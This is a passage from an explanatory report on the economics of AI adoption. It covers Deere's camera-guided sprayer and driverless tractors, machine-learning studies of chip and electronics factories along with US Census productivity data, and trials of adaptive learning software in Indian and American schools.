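Deere's advertised promise that customers who save nothing pay nothing covers the fee but not the equipment. The fee also takes most of the savings when the herbicide is cheap. In the Arkansas budget, glyphosate cost about $6.30 per acre, so a farmer who sprayed only glyphosate would keep just $1.30 after the fee for each acre left unsprayed.

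### Who adopts precision farming, and what they earn

See & Spray follows other "precision agriculture" tools, which use satellite positioning and sensors to treat each part of a field differently. In a 2024 report, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, said that 27% of American farms and ranches used such tools. The obstacles it listed included high upfront costs and worries about who controls farm data.

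Adoption depends strongly on farm size. According to the US Department of Agriculture, 70% of large crop farms and 52% of midsize ones used automatic steering in 2023, but few small ones did. A big farm can spread the cost of a machine over more acres, as in the break-even example.

Profit gains have been modest. David Schimmelpfennig, an economist at the department, estimated in 2016 that satellite-based mapping raised operating profit on maize farms by almost 3%, automatic guidance by 2.5%, and equipment that varies seed or fertiliser rates by 1.1%. Better management may explain some of these gains, even after his statistical corrections. His estimates cover older tools, but they are in the same range as the likely cost saving from See & Spray.

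### Driverless tractors

See & Spray opens and closes nozzles all day without human approval, so it already has some autonomy. But it can only spray or withhold what is in the tank, and a driver in the cab can stop it. A driverless tractor is just as narrow but far more autonomous. In 2022, Deere presented one that prepares soil. The farmer takes it to the field, starts it from a phone and leaves. Its cameras cover every direction, and it stops if its software detects an obstacle. Under Aguirre's three-property test, it would be in the same category as the driverless car.

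The harm the sprayer can do is limited because it works slowly, inside a mapped boundary, on private land where few people walk, and the farmer can stop it remotely. Its software also cannot take over another machine or find a new task.

Within that boundary, however, a heavy tractor can kill someone. A weed detector is still useful if it misses 9 small pigweeds in 100, but that error rate would be unacceptable for detecting people. People are much easier to detect than small weeds, but dust or a tall crop can hide a child. Taking the driver out of the cab, however, protects them from tractor overturns, which have long been a major cause of death on American farms. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, partly because the main US survey of workplace injuries leaves out farms with fewer than 11 employees.

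Farmers can save some labour without removing the driver. In *Inside John Deere’s tech innovation strategy* (Daily, 2026), a Deere executive says automation on the company's largest combine harvester can raise productivity by up to 20% with an operator still in the cab. This is the manufacturer's upper figure, so the gain on a typical farm should be smaller.

### Dependence on the manufacturer

A farmer can inspect a field after spraying but not the classifier. Deere changes the classifier through software updates, and the same sensitivity level may work differently afterwards. For example, the setting used in the Arkansas and Mississippi study fell between two of the levels on the 2024 machines. The display also did not show what size of weed each level was likely to miss. Avent and colleagues propose that farmers choose a weed size instead and let the software set the threshold, which would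 give them more useful control.

The fee creates another problem. Deere earns more when the machine sprays less, and so does the farmer in the short run, but only the farmer bears the later cost of surviving weeds. The farmer can override the AI simply and reliably by going back to spraying the whole field, as long as the machine runs.

Repairs have long been a source of dispute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission and five states reached a proposed settlement with Deere over allegations that the company restricted access to repair tools, software and parts, according to The Iola Register's *John Deere expands reach into AI*. Deere would have to offer farmers and independent repair shops the same resources as its authorised dealers. The settlement would not by itself let a farmer keep an older version of the weed detector or take field records to a competitor.

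A manufacturer with remote access can also disable machines. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of Deere equipment from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, only to find that someone had locked it remotely. The lock helped the rightful owner in that case, but a hacker with the same access could stop work on many farms during harvest.

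## Machine learning in factories, from one production line to national data

A camera-guided sprayer comes with a model that its maker has already trained, but a factory often has to train a model on records from its own machines and then change how people work in order to use it. On a single production line, this can bring gains within months. But in the most detailed national data, American manufacturers that used more AI were at first less productive than similar ones that used less.

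### Finding the causes of defects in a chip factory

For *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (2022), Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel worked with Hitachi ABB, which makes high-power semiconductors in Lenzburg, Switzerland. Its transistor chips start as thin slices of silicon called wafers, which go through 200 production steps in batches of 25. The company cuts each finished wafer into 62 chips, tests them and scraps those that fail. The share that pass is called the yield. When the yield is low, engineers know that something went wrong, but not at which of the 200 steps.

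The company had records of 1,197 batches, or about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 measurements for each batch, such as gas flows, pressures and particle counts. Engineers usually look for measurements that rise or fall with the yield. Only one of the 3,614 had a correlation with yield above 0.25. Some faults may depend on combinations, for example if one machine damages wafers only after a particular other machine has handled them.

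Senoner and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict a batch's yield from all its measurements. They used gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. To keep the real yields confidential, the company rescaled them so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best 100. On 240 batches not used in training, the model's predictions were off by 6.2 points on average, compared with 9.1 points for always guessing the average yield.

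A prediction alone does not tell an engineer what to fix. The researchers used SHAP values, a method based on game theory, to divide each prediction among the measurements:

predicted yield = average prediction + sum of the contributions of all measurements

The method finds a measurement's contribution by comparing predictions with and without it, in every combination with the others, and averaging the differences. Suppose the average prediction is 82 and the model predicts 60 for a batch with two unusual measurements, A and B. It would predict 76 with only A and 70 with only B. A lowers the prediction by 6 points on its own and by 10 when B is also present, so its average contribution is −8. By the same calculation, B's contribution is −14. Together they account for the full 22-point gap between 82 and 60.

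The researchers then averaged the absolute values of each measurement's contributions and added up the averages for each production step. For 159 of the 200 steps, the total was negligible. The two highest totals were for an implantation step, which puts impurities into the silicon, and an etching step, which removes material from the surface.

### The change to the machines and the field test

Hitachi ABB agreed to test two changes. Its engineers could not directly set the measurements in the implantation and etching steps, but they suspected that the readings depended on which machine did the work. The factory could use any of three machines for implantation and four for etching. According to the model, two of the implantation machines lowered the yield by 11 to 13 points, while the third raised it slightly. Two of the etching machines lowered it by about 13 points. The researchers proposed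 sending wafers through the best machine at each step and using the others for work where they seemed to do no harm.

For the test, the company made a new batch of 24 wafers and split it into four groups of six. Every group went through the same machines except at the two steps.

| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Yield (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | Worst | 38.2 |
| Best | Worst | 50.6 |
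| Worst | Best | 85.7 |
| Best | Best | 86.0 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows exaggerates the benefit, because the factory did not normally send wafers through the worst machine at both steps. The average past batch scored 82.1, and the company found that the two changes together cut the number of lost chips by 21.7% compared with that average. Chip makers' yields are usually between 85% and 95%, so a cut of this size would give a factory roughly 1% to 4% more good chips from the same wafers.

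Almost all of the gain came from the etching machine, even though the model had ranked the implantation step first. Senoner and colleagues explain that the factory had used its bad implantation machines more often, so they accounted for more of the past variation. A chip can be lost only once, so two remedies together may save few more chips than either one alone. The company's experts later suggested physical causes: the bad implantation machines tended to shed particles, and the loading mechanism on one type of etching machine scratched the wafers.

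The test was small, with one batch and six wafers in each group, and the 21.7% compares six new wafers with a historical average. The company then used the method for another chip, whose low yield nobody could explain. Losses of that chip were 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than in February to June. There was no comparison group this time, and a product that managers pick because it is doing badly may recover anyway. But the model identified two steps, both of which the company's usual tools had missed.

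*AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports a smaller gain at another chip maker, where engineers wanted a decision tree they could read. The developers used a more accurate neural network to improve the tree. The engineers then controlled some pressures and acid concentrations more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

Senoner and colleagues point out that their model finds correlations, so engineers have to look for a plausible cause and test it. The model also cannot recommend anything the factory has never tried. If an oven has always been too hot, the records contain no cooler batches to learn from. The researchers expect the method to work less well where most work is manual, because factories record little about it.

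### Inspectors with and without an explanation

Inspectors on a production line have seconds to consider what a model has found, while the engineers at Hitachi ABB had weeks. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with one shift of workers at a Siemens electronics factory. Each worker had 35 minutes to check 200 images for missing, wrong or faulty components. They made 9,600 checks in total, which implies 48 workers.

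All the workers saw a picture of a faultless product and an AI model's quality score for the item, from 0 to 100. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing where the model had found a likely defect. The table gives the results, with the middle row calculated from the other two.

| | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective products caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
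| Good products accepted | 95.2% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Average of the two rates | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI would have done without them. They overruled 6.5% of its correct predictions, compared with 1.4% among workers with the heatmap. Workers with the heatmap did slightly better than the AI alone, mainly because they rejected fewer good products. Both groups took about five seconds per image, so the heatmap improved quality without slowing the workers down.

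The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show how much the AI improved on ordinary inspection. The AI alone did almost as well as the better group in the table. The best argument for still keeping inspectors is that workers with the heatmap corrected 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, and such errors could become more common if dust settled on the camera or the lighting changed.

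### Tens of thousands of American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to study how AI affects whole businesses. One of their datasets combines data on the output, staff and equipment of about 28,500 plants in 2021 with a survey on technology and management. The other covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017.

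The 2021 survey asked whether plants used AI for six purposes, including quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether they used technologies such as machine vision. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of plants used any AI. Among plant managers, 43% named cost as a reason for delaying or avoiding AI, 28% saw no use for it and 12% lacked the expertise. The survey offers very little evidence about general models because ChatGPT did not yet exist.

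The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use. The effects below are for a plant or firm one standard deviation higher on the index.

In a simple comparison, plants with more AI had about 10% higher value added, largely because big plants use more of it. When McElheran and colleagues compared plants of similar size, industry, management, workforce and equipment, those with more AI had 1.3% lower total factor productivity. They then followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017, which removes the effect of permanent differences between firms, such as a good location. They assumed that hardly any of the firms had used AI in 2012. Productivity fell by 1.9% at firms that took up more AI, relative to other firms.

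A new manager who arrived along with the AI could still distort both comparisons. The researchers therefore looked for an "instrument", something that influences AI use but has no other connection with productivity. They chose whether the plant's manager had named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants whose managers had not named it scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their labour productivity was lower by 0.064 on a logarithmic scale. If the whole productivity gap is due to AI, then

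effect of AI = productivity gap ÷ gap in AI use = −0.064 ÷ 0.083 = −0.77

which is a loss of about 54%. Once the researchers allowed for each plant's equipment, the loss in total factor productivity was 44%.

This startling figure depends on dividing by a very small number, so any other difference between the two groups of plants would be magnified about twelve times. For instance, managers who name expertise as an obstacle may already have found a use for AI and worked out what it requires, which could mean their plants are better run. McElheran and colleagues partly address this concern. Among workshops that make custom products, and among firms with a single plant, managers' responses about expertise had no clear relationship with AI use. The responses had no clear relationship with productivity either, as one would expect if they were linked to productivity only through AI use.

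They also say that the 44% applies only to plants where expertise determined whether they used AI, about 3% of the sample. They argue that the other estimates are too low because errors in measuring AI use make its effect look smaller. But the instrument also gives an estimated fall in annual profit of about $11 million, which is as much as an average plant in the sample earns. The losses of 1% to 2% are a safer guide to what happened at most plants.

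*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* is still marked as preliminary. In 2025 the Census Bureau published an earlier abstract that claimed "causal evidence" of an early loss and a later gain. The abstract of the December version no longer includes the word "causal", but the conclusion still includes the claim that AI causes the losses.

### Recovery, and the difference between old and young firms

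Among firms still operating in 2021, those that used more AI in 2017 had since increased their employment by 0.8% more than other firms, their revenue by 0.5% more and their labour productivity by 0.3% more. These gains are small compared with the earlier loss of 1.9%, so the average firm had probably not fully recovered by 2021. The figures leave out firms that closed, which makes the recovery look better than it was. McElheran and colleagues don't know when each firm adopted AI, so they cannot say how long the recovery takes.

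The averages hide a large difference by age. For the period from 2012 to 2017, the researchers' estimates imply roughly

change in productivity = 0.079 − 0.031 × ln(age of the firm in years)

By this formula, a five-year-old firm that adopted more AI became about 3% more productive, a firm about 13 years old saw no change, and a 30-year-old firm became about 2.5% less productive. The exact ages are uncertain, but the tendency for older firms to do worse is statistically clear. Firms trying to expand into new markets also lost less productivity than others, possibly because they could sell the extra output once the technology worked.

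Older plants may have lost more because they had more established routines to disrupt. In plants over 25 years old, heavier AI use went with a decline in established management routines. Ordinary workers reviewed production figures less often, and fewer of them knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that this decline explains about half of these plants' fall in productivity. The share is closer to a third on the logarithmic scale of their own estimates. These estimates rely on the same instrument as the 44% figure and need the same caution.

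### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Economists call a loss followed by a larger gain a productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson attributed it in 2021 to investments that rarely appear in company accounts. Before a model is useful, a firm has to connect machines to a database, label images of defects, retrain staff and rearrange the work. This work takes paid hours but produces no goods to sell, so measured productivity falls even if the time is well spent. Later, the firm produces more by using the data and skills it has built up. Since nobody counted these as capital, measured productivity then rises more than actual productivity.

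In this account, mismeasurement makes the early loss look larger than it is. McElheran and colleagues think most of the loss they found came from real disruption, because they could see signs of it inside the plants. Greater use of AI led to larger stocks of unfinished goods, which factories keep between steps when they cannot rely on every step to run smoothly. It also led to more robots and, in the short run, fewer workers. A plant may run its old process alongside the new one as a backup, and a system that learns by trying different machine settings will sometimes try bad ones.

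When a hypothetical factory with five identical lines and 100 workers introduces AI on one line first, that line can improve while the plant as a whole gets worse.

| | Parts from the first AI line | Parts from the other four lines | Workers | Parts per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2,000 | 8,000 | 100 | 100.0 |
| First year | 2,100 | 7,680 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Fourth year | 2,100 | 8,400 | 102 | 102.9 |

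In the first year, the line with AI makes 5% more parts. But the plant's best engineers spend much of their time on it, and output on the other lines falls by 4%. A study of the AI line would correctly report a 5% gain, while a national survey would correctly record a 2.2% fall in the whole plant's productivity. By the fourth year the other lines have AI too, and the plant is more productive than before it adopted AI, even after hiring two people to maintain the models.

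Hitachi ABB was also better prepared than most factories, with highly automated production and an already detailed record of every batch. The field test measured the yield from better machines once the model existed, but did not count the time researchers and engineers had spent building it. Factories without good records would have to pay for them first. They are also unlikely to attract researchers who want to test a model, so published experiments tend to come from factories where AI is most likely to succeed.

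Plant-level figures can also miss benefits elsewhere in a company. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI had about 40% higher labour productivity if they belonged to firms that used it in other plants. The estimate relies on the same kind of instrument and seems too large to take literally. But if one factory's model helps engineers at another, a study of only the first factory will include the model's full cost while missing some of its benefit.

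### Predictive analytics and European firms

Simpler forecasting software spread through American factories well before AI did. The Census survey counted it separately as "predictive analytics", meaning statistical models or algorithms that use past data to forecast events. By 2021 about 65% of plants used it, nearly three times as many as used AI. In an earlier study, Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and McElheran found that it raised productivity only in some plants, depending on how they were organised. Plants that made a few products in large volumes were best placed to gain.

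McElheran and colleagues found something similar for AI. In plants with continuous production, where material flows through in a steady stream, the estimated loss was about half that in the full sample and was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Steady production gives a model many similar examples to learn from, whereas a workshop that makes each order differently may never have enough. Plants that already used predictive analytics also tended to use more AI, presumably because their data was in order and their managers were used to acting on forecasts.

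European results look more favourable. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) analysed surveys and accounts from more than 12,000 European and American firms between 2019 and 2024. They estimate that AI raised labour productivity in the European Union by 4%, with no loss of jobs. Firms that used AI paid higher wages, and medium and large firms gained more than small ones. Gains were also larger at firms that invested in software, data or training, which fits the explanation for the J-curve.

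To separate the effect of AI from the tendency of better firms to adopt it, the researchers matched each European firm with American firms of the same sector and size, and with similar investment, innovation and management. They used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI to predict whether the European firm would. A European firm's good management cannot influence adoption in America, so it should not distort the result. But growing demand for a product on both continents could still lead firms to buy AI and also make them more productive.

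The European and American studies differ in which firms they cover and what they measure, so their results do not show that AI works in European factories and fails in American ones. Aldasoro and colleagues include all sectors except finance and count big data analytics as AI. Their sample includes both long-time users and recent adopters, so the average may combine early losses with later gains. They attribute the 4% gain to capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per worker. This need not raise total factor productivity, the measure that fell by 1% to 2% in the United States.

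### Outdated models and too much trust

A factory model that works well at first can become less accurate, a problem engineers call model drift. Because the model was trained on past production, its predictions get worse as tools wear out, suppliers change or engineers repair a machine. If Hitachi ABB fixed the loading mechanism that scratched its wafers, a model trained on the old records would still rate that machine as one of the worst. The results from the company's second chip cover only two months after the change, which is too short to determine how often a model needs retraining.

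Drift is easy to miss because the model keeps producing scores that look just like the old ones. The best protection is a check that does not rely on the model. Hitachi ABB tests every chip electrically at the end of production, so it would see the yield fall. A factory that uses AI for its final inspection may not learn about missed defects until customers complain, unless people regularly recheck a sample of products without seeing the AI's score.

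People can also follow wrong advice too readily. In the Siemens experiment, workers who saw only the score accepted 13.6% of the AI's wrong predictions, while those who also saw the heatmap accepted 3.1%. In a similar experiment by the same researchers, with radiologists looking for lung lesions in X-rays, the heatmap seemed to have the opposite effect. The radiologists accepted 49% of the AI's wrong predictions with a heatmap and 42% without one. Explanations may protect against over-reliance only if people can check them. A factory worker can compare the marked spot with a picture of a faultless product and see that a part is missing, but a radiologist has no such reference picture, so a coloured patch may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

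The decline in management routines at older American plants could make both problems worse. A worker who no longer reviews production figures is less likely to notice that a model has drifted, much like the grower who stops walking the fields. These systems are still fairly safe in terms of control. The Hitachi ABB model could not operate a machine, and the Siemens model only gave a score. Errors mostly result in scrap, returned products and lost output. A plant can go back to its old methods at any time, as long as it still employs people who know them.

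### Are factories moving to general models?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from narrow models, and factories have good reasons to keep using them. The model at Hitachi ABB was so small that an ordinary office computer needed about a second to calculate the contributions for all 957 batches used in training. A language model would add little to this task, because the data are numbers from machines and the answer is another number.

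General models are more useful for factory work that involves language, such as searching manuals, answering questions about faults and writing maintenance reports. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians does these tasks. China's plan for manufacturing calls for both general and narrow models. These examples suggest that in 2026 factories are keeping their narrow models and adding general ones, but one product and one government's plan are weak evidence of what most factories are doing.

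The Census results may not apply to these newer tools. A general model needs less training on a factory's own data, which could make the early loss smaller. But staff would still have to change their routines, connect the model to the plant's records and learn when not to rely on its output, and this would probably still be hardest at older plants.

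## Adaptive learning software in schools

A chip factory can count the good chips that leave the line. A school's output is harder to count, because it is what pupils know at the end of the year that they did not know at the start. Lessons are only an input. A teacher who gets through the whole textbook while half the class is lost has delivered every lesson but produced little learning. Economists therefore measure productivity in schooling as

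learning per hour = gain in test scores ÷ hours of instruction

learning per dollar = gain in test scores ÷ spending

If pupils in ordinary schools gain 0.4 standard deviations, and similar pupils using new software gain 0.6 in the same number of hours, the pupils using the software learn 50% more per hour. This comparison does not measure whether they later earn more.

Adaptive software is meant to raise productivity by giving each pupil exercises at the right level, which a teacher with 40 pupils can rarely do. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, tested children in government schools in the Indian state of Rajasthan and found that the average eighth-grader did mathematics at fourth-grade level. Some were at second-grade level and others at the level the curriculum expected.

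### How the software chooses an exercise

Cognitive Tutor, an American algebra program, keeps a running estimate of the probability that a pupil has mastered each skill. The usual method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which the psychologists Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in the mid-1990s. After a correct answer, the program calculates

P(mastered, given a correct answer) = P × (1 − s) ÷ [P × (1 − s) + (1 − P) × g]

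where P is the earlier estimate, s is the chance that a pupil who has the skill slips up, and g is the chance that a pupil without it guesses correctly. The program then allows for the chance t that the pupil learned the skill by doing the exercise:

new P = P(mastered, given the answer) + [1 − P(mastered, given the answer)] × t

Suppose the program estimates a 40% chance that a student knows a skill. It assumes a 10% chance that a student who knows the skill will slip and answer wrongly, a 20% chance that one who doesn't will guess correctly, and a 15% chance that a student who doesn't yet know the skill will learn it from each question. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12) = 75%, or 79% after allowing for learning. A second correct answer raises it to 95%, a common threshold for moving on to the next skill. A wrong first answer would instead lower the estimate to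 22%, and the program would set more practice on the same skill.

The formula uses only right and wrong answers, so a pupil who gets help from a friend will seem to know more than they do. Mindspark, an Indian program for mathematics and languages, also classifies mistakes by type, using records of millions of past answers. A child who thinks 0.35 is larger than 0.7 because 35 is larger than 7 needs a different exercise from one who misread the question. Mindspark begins with a diagnostic test, then chooses from a bank of more than 45,000 questions. Both programs are narrow because they select from material that people have written, whereas a tutor built on a language model can compose its own explanations.

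Matching exercises to a pupil's level seems to matter most for pupils who are behind. *Which Students Benefit from Personalized Learning?* (de Barros and Ganimian, 2021) reports a trial in which all 1,528 pupils used the same software. Some could open only exercises for their grade, while others got exercises for their individual level. Personalisation made no difference on average, but it raised the scores of initially weak pupils by 0.22 standard deviations.

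### The Delhi trial

The best-known evidence for adaptive software comes from after-school Mindspark centres in poor neighbourhoods of Delhi. For *Disrupting Education?*, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) offered applicants free places by lottery and compared the winners with the losers. After four and a half months, the winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.23 higher in Hindi.

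The working paper, also called *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2016), describes a trial with 619 pupils from government middle schools. The centres ran 90-minute sessions six days a week, split equally between the software and teaching by an assistant in groups of 12 to 15. Pupils who won a place attended 58% of the time on average, and the reported gains include those who rarely came. Over the same months, the weakest third of the comparison group made no measurable progress despite going to school.

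This is strong evidence that the centres worked, but it does not isolate the effect of the software. Winners got up to nine extra hours of teaching a week, half of them with an assistant, so the gain combines more hours with better use of each hour. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that the software did most of the teaching because the assistants mostly helped with homework and exam preparation, but no group in the trial received only the software or only the assistants' help.

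There were also practical reasons to doubt that schools could repeat the result. The pupils had volunteered, dedicated staff ran the centres, and a year's attendance cost $180 per pupil. A government school would have to include every child, use its existing teachers and take the time from other lessons.

### Mindspark during the school day

Muralidharan and Singh tested a version of Mindspark for schools. They paired each of 80 schools in Rajasthan with a similar one and randomly chose one school in each pair to get a computer lab. About 6,500 pupils in grades 1 to 8 used the software for six periods a week, mostly in place of ordinary mathematics and Hindi lessons. When there weren't enough computers, two pupils shared one. A locally hired supervisor, paid about $150 a month, looked after the machines and helped children log in but did not teach.

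| | Delhi centres | Rajasthan schools |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils offered Mindspark | 314 | About 6,500 |
| Length | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| Timing | After school, in addition to lessons | During school, mostly replacing lessons |
| Gain in mathematics (standard deviations) | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Gain in Hindi (standard deviations) | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Cost per pupil per year | $180 | $37 to $41 |

After a similar period of four to five months, the Rajasthan pupils had gained 0.15 in mathematics and 0.11 in Hindi, about half as much as in Delhi, for less than a quarter of the annual cost.

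This trial is also a better test of productivity because the software mostly replaced lessons. Comparison pupils gained 0.47 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.31 in Hindi over the 18 months, so the extra learning was about half of a normal gain in mathematics and two thirds in Hindi. The table below compares the extra learning with the extra spending on the two subjects, and its last column gives the ratio.

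| | Extra learning | Extra spending | Learning per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, mathematics | +22% | +15% | +6% |
| Primary, Hindi | +53% | +15% | +33% |
| Middle school, mathematics | +100% | +27% | +57% |
| Middle school, Hindi | +64% | +27% | +29% |

The middle-school figures slightly overstate the gains per dollar because they leave out the cost of extra class time. Head teachers there gave about 25% more time to mathematics and Hindi, partly at the expense of other subjects. Counting that time at the usual rate would reduce the gains per dollar to about 31% in mathematics and 8% in Hindi. But the extra time does not explain the learning itself, since the effects were nearly the same in classes whose total hours matched those of the paired comparison school.

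After about 30 months, the pupils were ahead by 0.24 in mathematics and 0.21 in Hindi, barely more than after 18 months. Muralidharan and Singh estimate that pupils keep only 60% to 70% of a test-score gain from one year to the next, so a school has to continue the programme to keep its pupils ahead. The schools in the study were also larger and better equipped than most in the state, and all had room for a lab. Even so, by 2024–25 Mindspark had spread to 2,217 government schools in 13 states.

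### A government programme in Andhra Pradesh

In the southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, the government runs an adaptive learning programme with software from the company ConveGenius. *Scaling the personalized adaptive learning program in Andhra Pradesh, India* (Cupito, 2025) describes how 520 schools each received 30 tablets and instructions to use them in two of the eight weekly mathematics periods. The software tests pupils before each chapter of the state curriculum, then assigns videos and questions to fill gaps in their knowledge.

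Michael Kremer, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics, led a randomised evaluation of adaptive learning software with colleagues from the University of Chicago and other universities. It covered 14,000 pupils in 120 schools between 2023 and 2025, according to the Indian education magazine EducationWorld. Kremer presented the results in Delhi in September 2025. UChicago Center in Delhi's *UChicago Study by Michael Kremer Highlights New Insights for EdTech Research* (2025) reported that pupils with the software gained nearly two additional years of learning in about 17 months. The New Indian Express' *How AP gave children two extra years of learning in 17 months* put the gain at 1.9 years and reported that these pupils learned 2.3 times as much as their peers.

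"Years of learning" may make the result sound larger than it is, because a modest gain equals many years where pupils learn little from ordinary lessons. The two figures are consistent if a year means what a pupil in the comparison schools learns in a year. If those pupils gained L years, the others gained 2.3 × L, and the difference of 1.3 × L is 1.9 when L is about 1.5, roughly the length of the trial. By the same method, the middle-school mathematics result in Rajasthan would be 1.5 extra years, because the pupils with Mindspark learned twice as much as the others in 18 months, but that gain was only 0.25 standard deviations.

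Students also spent surprisingly little time on the tablets. Unacademy, an exam-preparation company that summarised the press reports, put average use at 35.3 hours over the 17 months. If a period lasts 40 minutes, this is less than seven weeks of mathematics lessons. The software could have had such a large effect only if each hour on it taught students as much as many hours in class, or if the programme also changed how teachers taught.

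A full paper would help settle this and answer some questions about the trial's plans, but Muralidharan and Singh noted in October 2025 that none was yet public. Kremer's team registered the trial in January 2025, a year and a half after it began, so registration could not prevent earlier changes to the plan. According to the AEA RCT Registry (2026), a database of trial plans, the team drew the 60 schools with software from those already in the government programme, and each school's chance of selection depended on how much it had used the programme. Readers will need to know whether the 60 comparison schools came from the same pool. The final test was also on tablets, which may have favoured pupils who used tablets every week. The team has since compared paper and tablet tests to check for this.

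The same researchers ran an experiment on how the software chooses exercises. When a pupil was stuck, one version went back as far as three or four grades, and the other no more than one. In early results, pupils who got the longer review scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, but those scores came from the software's own tests, not an outside examination.

### Cognitive Tutor in American schools

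American schools are a harder test because most algebra classes there already have a trained teacher and pupils closer to grade level. Cognitive Tutor Algebra I is a complete course that combines software with a textbook and classroom teaching. John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, randomly assigned schools to adopt it or keep their usual course for two years. The *2023 ESSA Math Research Report* (2023) from Carnegie Learning, which sells the course, lists 147 schools in seven states and over 19,000 pupils in the study. EdSurge's *The Nature of Big Edtech Research* (2013) puts the number of pupils at 17,000.

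Pane and colleagues found that Cognitive Tutor Algebra I had no effect in the first year. In the second year, high schools with the course did about 0.2 standard deviations better. The estimate for middle schools was similar but too uncertain to rule out chance. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, gave the high-school study its top rating for design in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016).

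The delay resembles the slow start with AI in American factories, and the likely explanation is similar, since teachers had to learn a new way of running their classes. Because of this delay, researchers running a one-year trial would have concluded that the course did not work. Good evidence is slow and expensive to collect. EdSurge reported that the study took seven years and cost $6 million, and a software company can change its product considerably in that time.

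### Why reported effects differ so much

Reviews that pool many studies disagree even more than the individual trials. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations in 50 evaluations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 75th percentile. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of intelligent tutoring systems* (Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013), which covered only school mathematics, pooled 34 groups of pupils and found average gains of less than 0.1 standard deviations. It concluded that such software had "no negative and perhaps a small positive effect".

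Part of the difference comes from which studies each review included. But Kulik and Fletcher also found that the result depended heavily on whether evaluators wrote their own test or used a standardised one. A test written for a study usually concentrates on what the software teaches, so the same learning can produce a larger effect. Suppose pupils have practised ten skills, and the number they can do rises from four to eight. On a ten-question test of those skills, they gain 4 marks. If the standard deviation is 2.5 marks, the effect is 1.6 standard deviations. On a 50-question standardised test with only ten questions on those skills, they also gain 4 marks, but if the standard deviation is 10 marks, the effect is only 0.4.

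A standardised test can also fail to measure what pupils have learned. In Rajasthan, pupils with Mindspark did no better on the official examinations in grades 5 and 8, although they were well ahead on the researchers' tests. Muralidharan and Singh took the questions for those tests from outside sources, rather than tailoring them to the software, and covered a wide range of levels. The official papers cover only the work for each grade. More than 97% of the mathematics questions Mindspark gave eighth-graders were below eighth-grade level, so a child might progress from third-grade to fifth-grade work and still be unable to answer any more of the examination questions.

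Whether this counts as a success depends on what the school is for. A child who can finally do long division has learned something useful, but the examination result may decide whether they can continue their education. The teachers in Rajasthan seem to have understood this, since nearly all of them found Mindspark useful, but mainly for understanding rather than for examinations.

The measured gain also depends on what the software is compared with. Pupils who use it in addition to their lessons should gain more than those who lose lessons to make room for it, and weak lessons are easier to improve on than good ones. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations over an ordinary algebra course in the United States is therefore harder to achieve than the same gain over a class in which the weaker pupils were learning almost nothing.

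### Supervision, timetable and use

In the third year in Rajasthan, the programme saved money by sharing each lab supervisor among three or four schools, and use of the software soon fell by about half. The software recorded every session, so the organisers noticed the drop and contacted the schools. Use recovered within months but was still about 15% lower over the year as a whole. The estimated yearly benefit fell from 0.14 to 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics and from 0.12 to 0.07 in Hindi. These estimates are not precise enough to prove a decline, but pupils seemed to learn as much per hour of use as before, which suggests that any decline came from the lost hours.

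A trial in 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, tested the effect of supervising students' sessions with learning software. All the schools had access to Khan Academy, a free library of lessons and exercises. Some, chosen at random, also got a person whose only job was to keep the sessions running. In those schools, use rose from 7 minutes a week to 47, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks, a much larger benefit than the other schools got from the same software.

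Teachers' support can determine whether a programme helps or harms. Muralidharan and Singh cite a video-based programme in Pakistan that raised scores when it trained and involved teachers, and lowered them when it did not. They also list programmes in India, Brazil and Colombia that replaced lessons with software and had no effect or a negative one. Andhra Pradesh appointed 26 district officers to visit schools and discussed the software in regular review meetings, according to The New Indian Express. Central Square Foundation (2026), a partner in the programme, lists teacher training, enough devices and continued monitoring among the conditions for success, none of which are included in the purchase price of the software.

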